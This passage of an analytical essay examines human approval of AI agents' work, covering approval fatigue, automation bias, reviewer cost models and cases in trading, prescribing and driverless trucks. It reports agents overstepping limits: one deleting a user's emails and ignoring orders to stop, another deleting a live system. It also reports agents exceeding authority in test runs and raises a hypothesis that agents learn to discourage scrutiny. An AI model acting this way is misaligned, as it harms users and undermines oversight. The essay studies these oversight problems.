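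Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it earns more when customers give its agents more work, and in the same study it advises lawmakers not to require human approval of every action. Anthropic discloses most of these weaknesses itself. The data end in early 2026, and models have become much more capable since. The overhang may have grown as a result, or it may have shrunk because users now give agents more autonomy.

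### Whether one system has one safe level of autonomy

The definition of a deployment overhang assumes that there is some amount of autonomy a system can handle. Anthropic's later work casts doubt on this assumption. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. Claude took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about twelve per instruction from an expert.

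The experts also got better results. Sessions ended in success, with hard evidence such as passing tests, 15 per cent of the time for novices and 28 to 33 per cent of the time for people with at least intermediate knowledge of the subject. This held when the researchers compared similar kinds of work of similar value. A novice who keeps the agent on a short lead may therefore be judging correctly that she could not direct it or catch its mistakes, even though an expert could safely give the same software more freedom. (Claude rated both the users' expertise and the sessions' success from the same transcripts, so part of the link may come from how it reads them.)

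An agent also has to respect the limits its user sets. According to SmarterArticles' blog post *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw in February 2026 to suggest which emails to delete, and told it not to act without permission. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but on Yue's much bigger real inbox the agent began deleting messages and kept going when Yue told it to stop. The post also reports an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents went beyond their authority in 19.2 per cent of test runs. Test runs may be harder than a firm's ordinary work, but these results give a manager some reason to discount a successful trial.

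### Algorithm aversion

Long before companies used AI agents, psychologists found that people can be too quick to give up on software. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on forecasting tasks, such as predicting how well business students would do. Participants first saw forecasts made by a statistical model, a person, both or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or the person's.

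Participants who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake. Reacting more strongly to a software error can be reasonable, because a faulty program misreads every doctor's note in the same format, while a tired employee may misread just one. But these participants had seen the model's whole record, and many still bet their own money on the worse forecaster.

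If firms behaved in the same way, they would trust an agent less as they saw more of it, but experienced Claude Code users delegate more. One possible reason is that those users can correct the agent. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up study, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly, and that how much they could adjust them made little difference. An approval step may similarly reassure a nervous manager, who accepts the agent only because somebody can still reject its work. Removing the step could then lead the company to use the agent less.

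That final say can make decisions worse. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test recommended which applicants to hire, but managers could overrule it. An early draft of the paper, which covered 131 of the firms' locations, found that hires stayed about 15 per cent longer after the firms introduced the test. Among managers with similar groups of applicants, those who overruled the test more often made worse hires on average. The firms presumably let managers overrule the test because managers might notice things it missed, but the exceptions seem to have reflected bias or poor judgement more often than useful knowledge.

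If a refund reviewer also rejects good decisions, a firm that keeps the reviewer may be paying for worse results. Still, a test that ranks job applicants is a much narrower tool than an AI agent, and the study judged hires mainly by how long they stayed in the job.

More recent evidence suggests that people resist AI's advice too little. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 specialists in working out causes from data each analysed a dataset with an AI agent's help. At four points, the agent favoured one of two defensible options, which had been picked by a coin flip without the specialists' knowledge. The specialists chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the agent had no influence.

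Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. But people who shared the earlier participants' aversion would be unlikely to have agreed with it so often. The difference may be that these people had not just watched their assistant fail. Aversion is therefore a more plausible explanation when a firm tightens its rules after one embarrassing error than when it adds approval steps before its agents have done anything wrong.

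### Why slow delegation can be sensible

Other researchers would also expect slow change, even if firms were not biased or mistaken. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, regard AI as a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in AI's capabilities, will limit how fast it transforms society. In one of their examples, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years.

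Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, gave a longer version of the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Factories gained little from electricity for decades, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it. An owner who kept a steam engine during those years may have had good reason, since switching to an electric motor would have saved little. An approval step may likewise be worth keeping until the company has built the spending limits, logs and audits that would replace it.

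In work where mistakes can kill, the authors see safety as a major reason for delay. Their example is a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then the doctor had usually spotted the problem.

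Healthcare vendors still promise far more autonomy than hospitals allow. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) reports that systems sold as capable of autonomous clinical reasoning work as tightly constrained assistants once hospitals install them. The paper argues that a score of 95 per cent on autonomous diagnosis is a poor measure of whether a system is ready for a job in which a clinician will always supervise it, and it does not conclude that hospitals are too timid.

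Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced. A manager who reads about AI's successes in mathematics but still checks the business plans it writes may be right to treat the two differently.

Even a company that knows its agents well can leave some of their capacity unused. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents' working hours there outnumbered employees' by six to one in August 2026. Non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents waiting for human input accounted for 80 per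 cent of the delays in Claude sessions. Unfamiliarity can't explain this, and Anthropic is unlikely to underrate its own product. Its employees are short of attention, so an idle agent isn't in itself evidence that anyone distrusts it.

None of this justifies every delay. Kapoor and colleagues think that slowing down can buy time to shape a technology's effects, but that preserving the status quo for its own sake blocks progress, as with resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. The travel company can tell which kind of delay its review is by counting the refunds its reviewer corrects. If she catches 60 per cent of errors, she will correct about 24 of the month's 4,000 refunds when the agent gets 1 per cent wrong, and two or three when it gets 0.1 per cent wrong. A company that has paid for a year of such reviews and never counted the corrections is probably employing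 the reviewer out of habit.

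## The view that human approval is often a formality

Few corrections can also mean that the reviewer is not looking. Suppose she corrects three of the month's 4,000 refunds. The agent may have made five mistakes, of which she caught three, or it may have made 40, of which she approved 37. The company's log shows 3,997 approvals in both cases.

People who regard human approval as a formality think many firms trust AI more than their policies suggest. They argue that a rule requiring somebody to approve every payment hardly limits an agent if that person approves everything. In the refund model, *c*, the share of errors the reviewer catches, is then close to zero, and the company relies on its agent about as much as a rival with no approval step.

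Even when approval is a formality, the company's managers may distrust the agent and wrongly believe that the reviewer reads every case. The review time they pay for is a clue to whether they trust it. At a staff cost of £24 an hour, a £4 review buys ten minutes of attention, while ten seconds cost about 7p. A manager who expected one refund in 100 to go wrong, at £2,000 each, would be unlikely to pay for only ten seconds.

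### What approval rates leave out

The best-known approval rate comes from Claude Code, which used to ask users by default before running a command or changing a file. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts. Its engineers described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent. Many users had also reduced the number of prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

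Good proposals would also produce a high approval rate. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user approves 99.9 per cent of prompts, which is more than real users do. A user who rejects 3 per cent at random matches the real figure without reading anything. Similarly, if an agent gets 1 per cent of refunds wrong, a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the errors and never refuses a good refund approves 99.4 per cent of cases, while one who never looks approves 100 per cent. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the figures are 99.94 and 100, so the approval rate shows less about the reviewer as the agent improves.

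Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents before starting a job. Anthropic treats this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than single commands. That is plausible, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with, and a user may reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach.

Planting errors is the cleanest way to tell whether people approve an AI's proposals because they are good or because they aren't paying attention, since the result doesn't depend on how many real mistakes the AI makes. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked with Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused.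 The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was about to replace the prompts with an automated classifier, a separate model that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so having a tester check the commands it allowed would have caught about 5 per cent of those it missed.

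These testers had no code of their own to lose, so the experiment probably understates how well people guard their own work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17 per cent (about nine) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what users wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

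Few workplaces plant errors to test their reviewers, and their ordinary records are much harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examined 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs at a large hospital system, where 389 radiologists signed the reports. In the first year after the hospitals introduced an AI tool, radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots it flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12 per cent. The researchers note that the doctors may have learned when the tool was right or simply begun to defer to it.

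Comparing reviewers with each other reveals more. Even after five years of AI use, some of these radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots and others accepted nearly all. If patients reach radiologists more or less by chance, the AI's quality can't explain so large a difference. Some radiologists must be rejecting too many flagged clots, or others too few. A firm with several reviewers could run the same comparison by assigning cases at random.

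### How people oversee agents at work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) examines what overseers do day to day. The researchers interviewed 17 experienced software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

Before an agent started, the developers set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete, and went over its plan. Sometimes they wrote the most important piece of code themselves. They reviewed the results afterwards, but they rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. The tasks were usually small, so there was often little to watch.

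The developers also took shortcuts in their reviews. Many assumed that an agent had followed its plan, or that code was correct because it passed its tests. They skimmed summaries and tended to trust the agent on subjects they knew little about. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". A log would record this as a thorough review, although the reviewer could not really judge the code.

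Some of these shortcuts are sensible. A good set of tests may catch more errors than a tired reader, and a developer who checks the tests carefully is still overseeing the agent. Several developers also put more effort into oversight when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that other systems would depend on, while another let agents "run wild" on demonstrations. Dhanorkar and colleagues do not treat their 17 interviews, mostly from one firm, as representative, and the study can't show how often the shortcuts let errors through.

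A reviewer who checks only the result can miss a faulty method when the result happens to be right. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on everyday research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check, and the scientists found the problem only when they went through the agent's steps. Similarly, the travel company's agent might pay a valid refund because the customer mentioned a hospital, without reading the doctor's note. A reviewer who checked only the decision would approve it without learning whether the agent would handle the next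 case correctly.

Reviewing an AI system's steps takes time, however. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read.

A person who approves each step as it comes up can agree to every one without seeing where they lead. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* describes a case where an agent fixed a problem by deleting and rebuilding a live system, which caused a thirteen-hour outage. The article notes that a record could list 47 approvals from a user without showing anything about the outcome.

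Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight needs. They build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice the more a machine does, so they are least prepared when it fails. The 2026 paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents to win approval, and tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, the agents may learn to present their work in ways that discourage scrutiny.

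Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives its user a page to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise an action in the middle of a plan she may not have followed. The drop in refusals during Anthropic's test sessions fits their account of fatigue. Their claims about long-term loss of skill rest partly on studies of other tasks, such as essay writing, and the feedback loop is still a hypothesis. Samir Passi co-wrote all three of these works on oversight, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

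### Automation bias and the opposite error

Automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's output too little, is older than AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces it largely to people's preference for mental shortcuts and describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

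Expertise only partly protects reviewers from an AI's mistakes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 to 45 per cent when it was wrong. More experienced radiologists resisted the wrong suggestions better but still followed many of them.

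A better AI can make human review worse. In a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua, recruiters who had a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Reading less carefully is partly a reasonable response to a more accurate tool, because each check is less likely to find a mistake, but these recruiters evidently checked too little.

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake and overrule an AI that is right. The most detailed evidence comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), in which 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five senior specialists.

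Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' assessments about 18 per cent closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when the AI was unsure. The researchers found that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight overall, which the researchers call *automation neglect*. The radiologists also treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray, so agreement between the two was weaker evidence than they assumed.

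Agarwal and colleagues concluded that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who has seen the AI's answer. They also found that many more cases would suit joint work if radiologists correctly combined the AI's answer with their own assessment. The study used an image-reading system published in 2019, and today's systems may express their uncertainty better.

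Automation bias and automation neglect can occur in the same office. A reviewer may approve a forged doctor's note because the agent accepted it, and an hour later refuse a valid one because the handwriting looks odd. Telling her to be more sceptical will probably reduce the first kind of mistake and increase the second.

### What human involvement adds on average

Judging whether reviewers do more good than harm takes many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments dated 2020 to 2023. It measured differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the usual spread of scores. A *g* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

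People working with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a *g* of −0.23. A great deal depended on which one that was:

| Better performer when working alone | Human and AI together, compared with the better performer |
|---|---|
| Human | +0.46 |
| AI | −0.54 |

A firm considering removing its reviewer already has the AI, so it needs to know whether the AI does better with her or without her. If the AI performs better than she does, these experiments favour leaving her out. In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does at an approval step.

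Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from a set of experiments with the same design. The AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, compared with 55 per cent for people alone and 69 per cent for the two together, so people's changes introduced four more errors than they fixed in every 100 reviews. The AI was also 73 per cent accurate at identifying birds, but people alone reached 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent, so people must have fixed at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 answers. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

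Newer models have not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments involving generative AI, and by October it covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). Results varied widely between experiments, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

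Evidence from medicine also supports this view. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues compared doctors who used ordinary reference material with doctors who consulted an AI either before or after forming their own opinion. Both groups with AI made better diagnoses than the group without it, but the trial did not show that doctors working with the AI did better than the AI alone.

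More and more jobs probably fall into the row of the table where the AI is better. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) reports that experts with doctorates answer about 65 per cent of questions correctly on GPQA, a test of advanced science, while the leading model scores about 94 per cent. But exam scores are a poor guide to decisions about refunds, because a clerk may know that a clinic has closed, or that the same customer fell ill before her last three holidays. Most of the experiments also measured average performance, so a firm that fears one ruinous error can't conclude from them that its reviewer is useless.

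### When a reviewer makes results worse

The refund model can include these wrong overrides. Let *w* be the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overrules, and *M* the company's loss each time she does so. As before, *p* is the agent's error rate, *L* the loss from an error, *B* the benefit of having a named person decide and *h* the cost of the review. The company should keep the reviewer when

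*c·p·L + B > h + w·(1 − p)·M*

The new term grows slightly as the agent improves, because there are more correct decisions for the reviewer to wrongly overrule. Suppose she reviews 4,000 refunds a month, catches 60 per cent of errors and wrongly overrules 1 per cent of correct decisions. Her review then has the following effect.

| Agent's error rate | Wrong decisions without her | Errors she corrects | Correct decisions she spoils | Wrong decisions with her |
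|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 120 | 38 | 118 |
| 1% | 40 | 24 | 40 | 56 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 2 | 40 | 42 |

The reviewer's own accuracy is the same in each case, but her effect depends on the AI's error rate. When that rate is 5 per cent, she removes two-fifths of the mistakes. At 1 per cent she adds to them, and at 0.1 per cent she increases them about tenfold. To avoid adding mistakes at the 1 per cent rate, she would have to overrule fewer than about six correct decisions in 1,000.

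Suppose a wrongly refused customer costs the company £300 in complaints and lost business, while a wrong payment still costs £2,000. With a 1 per cent error rate, the reviewer prevents £12 of losses per refund and causes £2.97, so she is still worth her £4. With a 0.1 per cent error rate, she prevents £1.20 and causes £3, so the company would lose money even if she worked for nothing. If *B* is zero, the break-even error rate rises from one refund in 300 to about one in 170.

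If she caught only 13.6 per cent of errors, like Anthropic's testers, she would prevent £2.72 of losses at the 1 per cent error rate. That is less than the £2.97 of losses she causes, even before counting her wages. But a reviewer who barely looks would probably also refuse fewer good refunds. If she approves everything, *c* and *w* are both zero, and the company loses only her wages and the time she adds, unless managers drop other safeguards because she has signed off. A hard-working reviewer with worse information than the agent can do much more damage.

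Companies are likely to notice wrong payments more often than wrong refusals. A wrong payment eventually turns up in the accounts, but when a customer accepts a wrong refusal, the customer loses up to £2,000 and the company keeps the money. Because this harm is external, the company has little reason to find out how large *w* is. Anthropic has at least published both figures for its classifier. Besides the misses, an early version wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. However, its study of human testers measured only the dangerous commands they missed.

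### What useful review requires

A full-time reviewer who spends 150 hours a month on 4,000 refunds has just over two minutes per refund to read the doctor's note, the booking and the refund terms. If the company sends her only 900, she has ten minutes for each. It could choose the largest payments, the cases in which a second model's decision differs from the agent's, and a random sample of the rest, so that she can also catch errors that both models miss.

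A reviewer also needs information that the agent did not give her. In the radiology experiment, on average, clinical history brought the radiologists' assessments 4 per cent closer to the specialists' opinion, while the AI's predictions brought them no closer. A refund reviewer who reads only the agent's summary of a doctor's note can't tell whether the agent misread it. She needs the note itself, and sometimes the clinic's telephone number. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's, so that it doesn't influence them. This slows every review, and it can't help a reviewer who knows less than the agent.

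Another option is to divide the work. For example, the agent could check the dates and amounts while the employee rings the clinic. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, arrangements where people and AI handled different parts of a task did better than others. This was only a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

The reviewer must be able to refuse. Passi and Singh argue that organisations often make people responsible for an agent without giving them the authority or resources to supervise it. If a reviewer needs her manager's permission to reject a payment, or has to fill in a long form, she will reject fewer, as the data-labelling experiment suggests. Targets for the number of cases cleared per hour have a similar effect, and Mitchell and colleagues would abolish them for overseers. They would also bar people from the job if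 they benefit when the agent's work is approved.

Finally, the reviewer must not see too many cases in a row. Anthropic's testers became much worse after 50 prompts, and an office reviewer may face more than that in a morning. Staying alert is even harder when errors are rare. If she checked 50 refunds a day and one in 1,000 contained an error, she would see a mistake about once every four working weeks.

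Planted errors can keep her in practice and give the company an estimate of *c*. If the company adds 50 false refunds a month, with the payments disabled, and she catches 30, her true catch rate is probably between 46 and 74 per cent. Planting valid refunds that look suspicious would let it estimate *w* in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such testing is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge staff.

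These conditions are expensive to meet for every case. Spending ten minutes on each of the 4,000 refunds would take more than four full-time reviewers, and the company may well have bought the agent to avoid employing them.

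## Whether human control follows error rates or legal blame

A company that pays for careful human review may doubt its AI, or it may need someone to answer for the outcome. Both reasons apply to most of the tasks that firms have people review, so finding out which matters more requires looking at tasks where only one applies.

| | Heavy legal blame for errors | Light legal blame for errors |
|---|---|---|
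| AI often errs | Both views predict that people stay | Only the reliability view predicts that people stay |
| AI rarely errs | Only the blame view predicts that people stay | Neither view predicts that people stay |

If firms have people oversee accurate AI where someone could sue, but let error-prone AI run unsupervised where nobody can, then legal blame explains human control better than error rates do. Error rates would be the better explanation if firms supervised error-prone AI even where nobody could sue, and left accurate AI unsupervised even where someone could.

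A big enough lawsuit can justify a reviewer on either view, because damages are part of *L*, the firm's loss from an error. Suppose one refund in a million led to a £1 million judgment against the travel company. A reviewer who caught 60 per cent of errors would save the company 60p per refund but cost it £4. If the company kept her anyway, it would be paying for someone to answer for the outcome, and only cases like that clearly support the blame view.

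Trading, prescribing, trucking, hiring and breast screening all have enough public information for a rough version of the test. These fields are not a random sample of what firms do, and some of the figures come from companies that sell the AI.

### Trading

Traders often lose money without breaking any law. When a fund makes a bad investment, the fund and its investors bear the loss, and the investors can usually withdraw their money but not sue. Firms face more blame when their trading software goes out of control. In 2012 a faulty update at the American broker Knight Capital flooded the market with unintended orders for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $440 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined it $12 million, less than 3 per cent of that loss. The rule Knight broke requires automatic limits on orders before they reach an exchange, but does not require a person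 to approve each order.

Supervisors don't seem to insist on a human in the loop either. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the international Financial Stability Board put more weight on a firm keeping overall accountability.

A bank would therefore face roughly the same legal risk from an AI agent as from an older fixed-rule trading program. Yet the industry has let fixed-rule programs trade for decades, while JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades. Legal risk can hardly explain that difference, but doubt about AI's reliability can, because a firm can test a fixed rule on years of past prices and know that it will do the same thing tomorrow.

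The comparison is imperfect because many of the older programs only carry out a person's decision, for example by selling 100,000 shares in small lots before the market closes. AI is moving into that work too. *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports on AI-driven execution with human oversight at the fund manager Acadian. Firms may be basing human control on whether a program makes decisions or only executes them, rather than on whether it uses AI or fixed rules. But some high-speed trading firms let fixed programs choose what to buy and sell, so that distinction can't be the whole explanation.

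An AI's error rate in this job is also hard to determine, because a good investment can lose money. Suppose an AI picks winners 52 per cent of the time. A fund would need to see about 4,900 independent trades to have an 80 per cent chance of telling it apart from a coin flip. A program that trades thousands of times a day produces that record within days, but a fund that makes 20 investments a month would need about 20 years. So a fund could have good reason to leave fast, repetitive trading to machines and keep the slow decisions for people, even if nobody could sue it.

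People in the industry mostly explain their caution by citing control of the technology. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reports that Citadel uses strict controls to keep agents inside designated environments. A partner at Bridgewater called the security and operational risks of autonomous agents an unresolved challenge, and Man Group's chief investment officer warned of "cognitive surrender" by staff who depend too much on AI. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders cite rogue agents and the value of human relationships, although they also have an interest in keeping their jobs. None of these people named liability, but an executive speaking at a conference is unlikely to say that the firm keeps traders so that it can fire one for a mistake.

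Many financial firms would struggle to check an outside supplier's AI even if they wanted to. 凤凰网 reports that in the British survey, only 24 per cent of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety.

### Prescribing acne treatment

Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne treatments to adults in Utah without an office visit. It uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data, and can choose only from treatments approved in advance. It does not prescribe oral medicines or treat severe acne. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, with 500 patients, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily.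 After that, a physician checks a sample every week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

A prescription normally needs a licensed prescriber, so the state had to relax its own rules, but it left the company's responsibility in place. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Patients whom the AI physically harms can still seek remedies from the company, as can all state bodies except the licensing division, which is a party to the agreement.

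A physician approves the prescription for Nolla's 50th patient but may never see the 700th, even though Nolla will be equally liable for both. If the approval step existed mainly so that someone would answer for the outcome, there would be no reason to drop it after 100 patients. The main thing that changes between the stages is how much evidence the state and the company have about the AI, as the reliability view predicts.

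The first 100 prescriptions will provide little evidence, however. Even if physicians approved all of them unchanged, the true rejection rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. After 600 patients without a rejection, it could still be 0.5 per cent. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the AI's recommendations in real cases. At 96 per cent, physicians would change about four of the first 100 prescriptions, and about 20 patients in the second stage would receive a prescription that the reviewing physician would not have chosen. In some of those cases, the physician would simply have preferred another reasonable cream. A patient can also stop using a cream that irritates her skin, so *L* is small for most mistakes.

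The case is weaker evidence of what a firm would choose, because the agreement binds Nolla to its oversight plan. Without it, Nolla might have dropped the physicians sooner. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). A physician who costs $150 an hour uses up that fee in two minutes, so Nolla has a strong reason to stop paying physicians to approve prescriptions, whatever the AI's error rate. Still, it agreed to remain liable for harm when the AI prescribes alone, as the maker of the eye-screening system IDx-DR did for its own product. A firm that mainly wanted a physician to take the blame would not have accepted that liability.

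Federal law could still require Nolla to bring physicians back. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. She asked whether the system needed approval as a medical device and whether an AI may prescribe at all. If a court ruled that an AI may not prescribe, Nolla would again need a physician for every prescription, even though the AI would be performing no worse than before.

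### Driverless trucks

Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, started a commercial service in Texas on 1 May 2025 with two driverless trucks built by PACCAR, as Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) reports. About two weeks later, a person was back behind the wheel. In *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, Aurora's chief executive, Urmson (2025), wrote that PACCAR had asked for this because of certain prototype parts in its trucks. After 2.7 million tests, Aurora was confident that safety did not require a person there, but it respected the request.

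The person in the seat only observes. The software remains responsible for every driving task, including pulling over in an emergency. An observer might smell overheating brakes or help after a breakdown, but can do little about a driving mistake, so *c*, the share of errors that the reviewer catches in the refund model, is close to zero. Doubt about the AI is therefore a poor explanation for paying an observer.

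PACCAR had its own reasons for caution, because its name is on the truck and people would connect it with any serious crash. It also presumably did not pay the observer. A company will ask for a safeguard that someone else pays for even if the benefit is tiny, so PACCAR's request is weak evidence of distrust. Aurora's response is more informative because it cost money. Aurora bought trucks from another manufacturer, International, and paid a contractor to fit them with its system. According to Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), these trucks would run without a "partner-requested observer".

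Aurora's new trucks went into service in July 2026 with no one behind the wheel, starting between Dallas and Houston (Lockridge, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, 2026). That month, PACCAR's chief executive said the company did not yet plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks (Transport Topics, *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*, 2026). Aurora then had 25 trucks in operation, only a handful of them the new model, and expected to have a couple of hundred by the end of the year. Volvo plans to begin driverless runs with Aurora's system in early 2027.

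Whether a person rides along with Aurora's software depends partly on who built the truck. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that human control follows the AI's error rate. But the new trucks also have newer hardware, and PACCAR's stated concern was about parts of the truck itself, so the vehicle as a whole may be more reliable in one case than in the other.

Aurora's safety record cannot settle the matter, because it is too short to show how often the system would cause the rarest and worst accidents. The system had covered nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June, according to 中财网's *Aurora二代无人驾驶硬件移除安全员加速规模商用* (2026), and Aurora (2026) says the system has caused no collisions. Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as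 safe as the average American driver. That is more than 600 times what Aurora had driven, so a truck maker could reasonably remain unsure how safe the system is.

Kodiak, a rival, seems to tie its decision more closely to evidence about its driving. Its observers can take control, but the company says its trucks now complete the Dallas–Houston run without them stepping in. Kodiak plans to remove the observers by the end of 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). In early September it said it had completed 93 per cent of its safety case, a structured argument that the trucks are safe enough to run alone. A firm that kept observers because it doubted its trucks' reliability would behave this way, although the schedule also suits investors.

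Texas does not require a person in the cab, and its traffic law treats the owner of the automated system as the operator, so someone is already legally responsible for a driverless truck. California requires companies to test with a driver first. Aurora and Kodiak received the state's first permits to test autonomous trucks in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026). Aurora therefore needs a driver in California for a system it runs with an empty driver's seat in Texas. The difference shows that a firm will obey a rule requiring a person, but it does not show how many people the firm would keep if there were no rule.

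### Hiring

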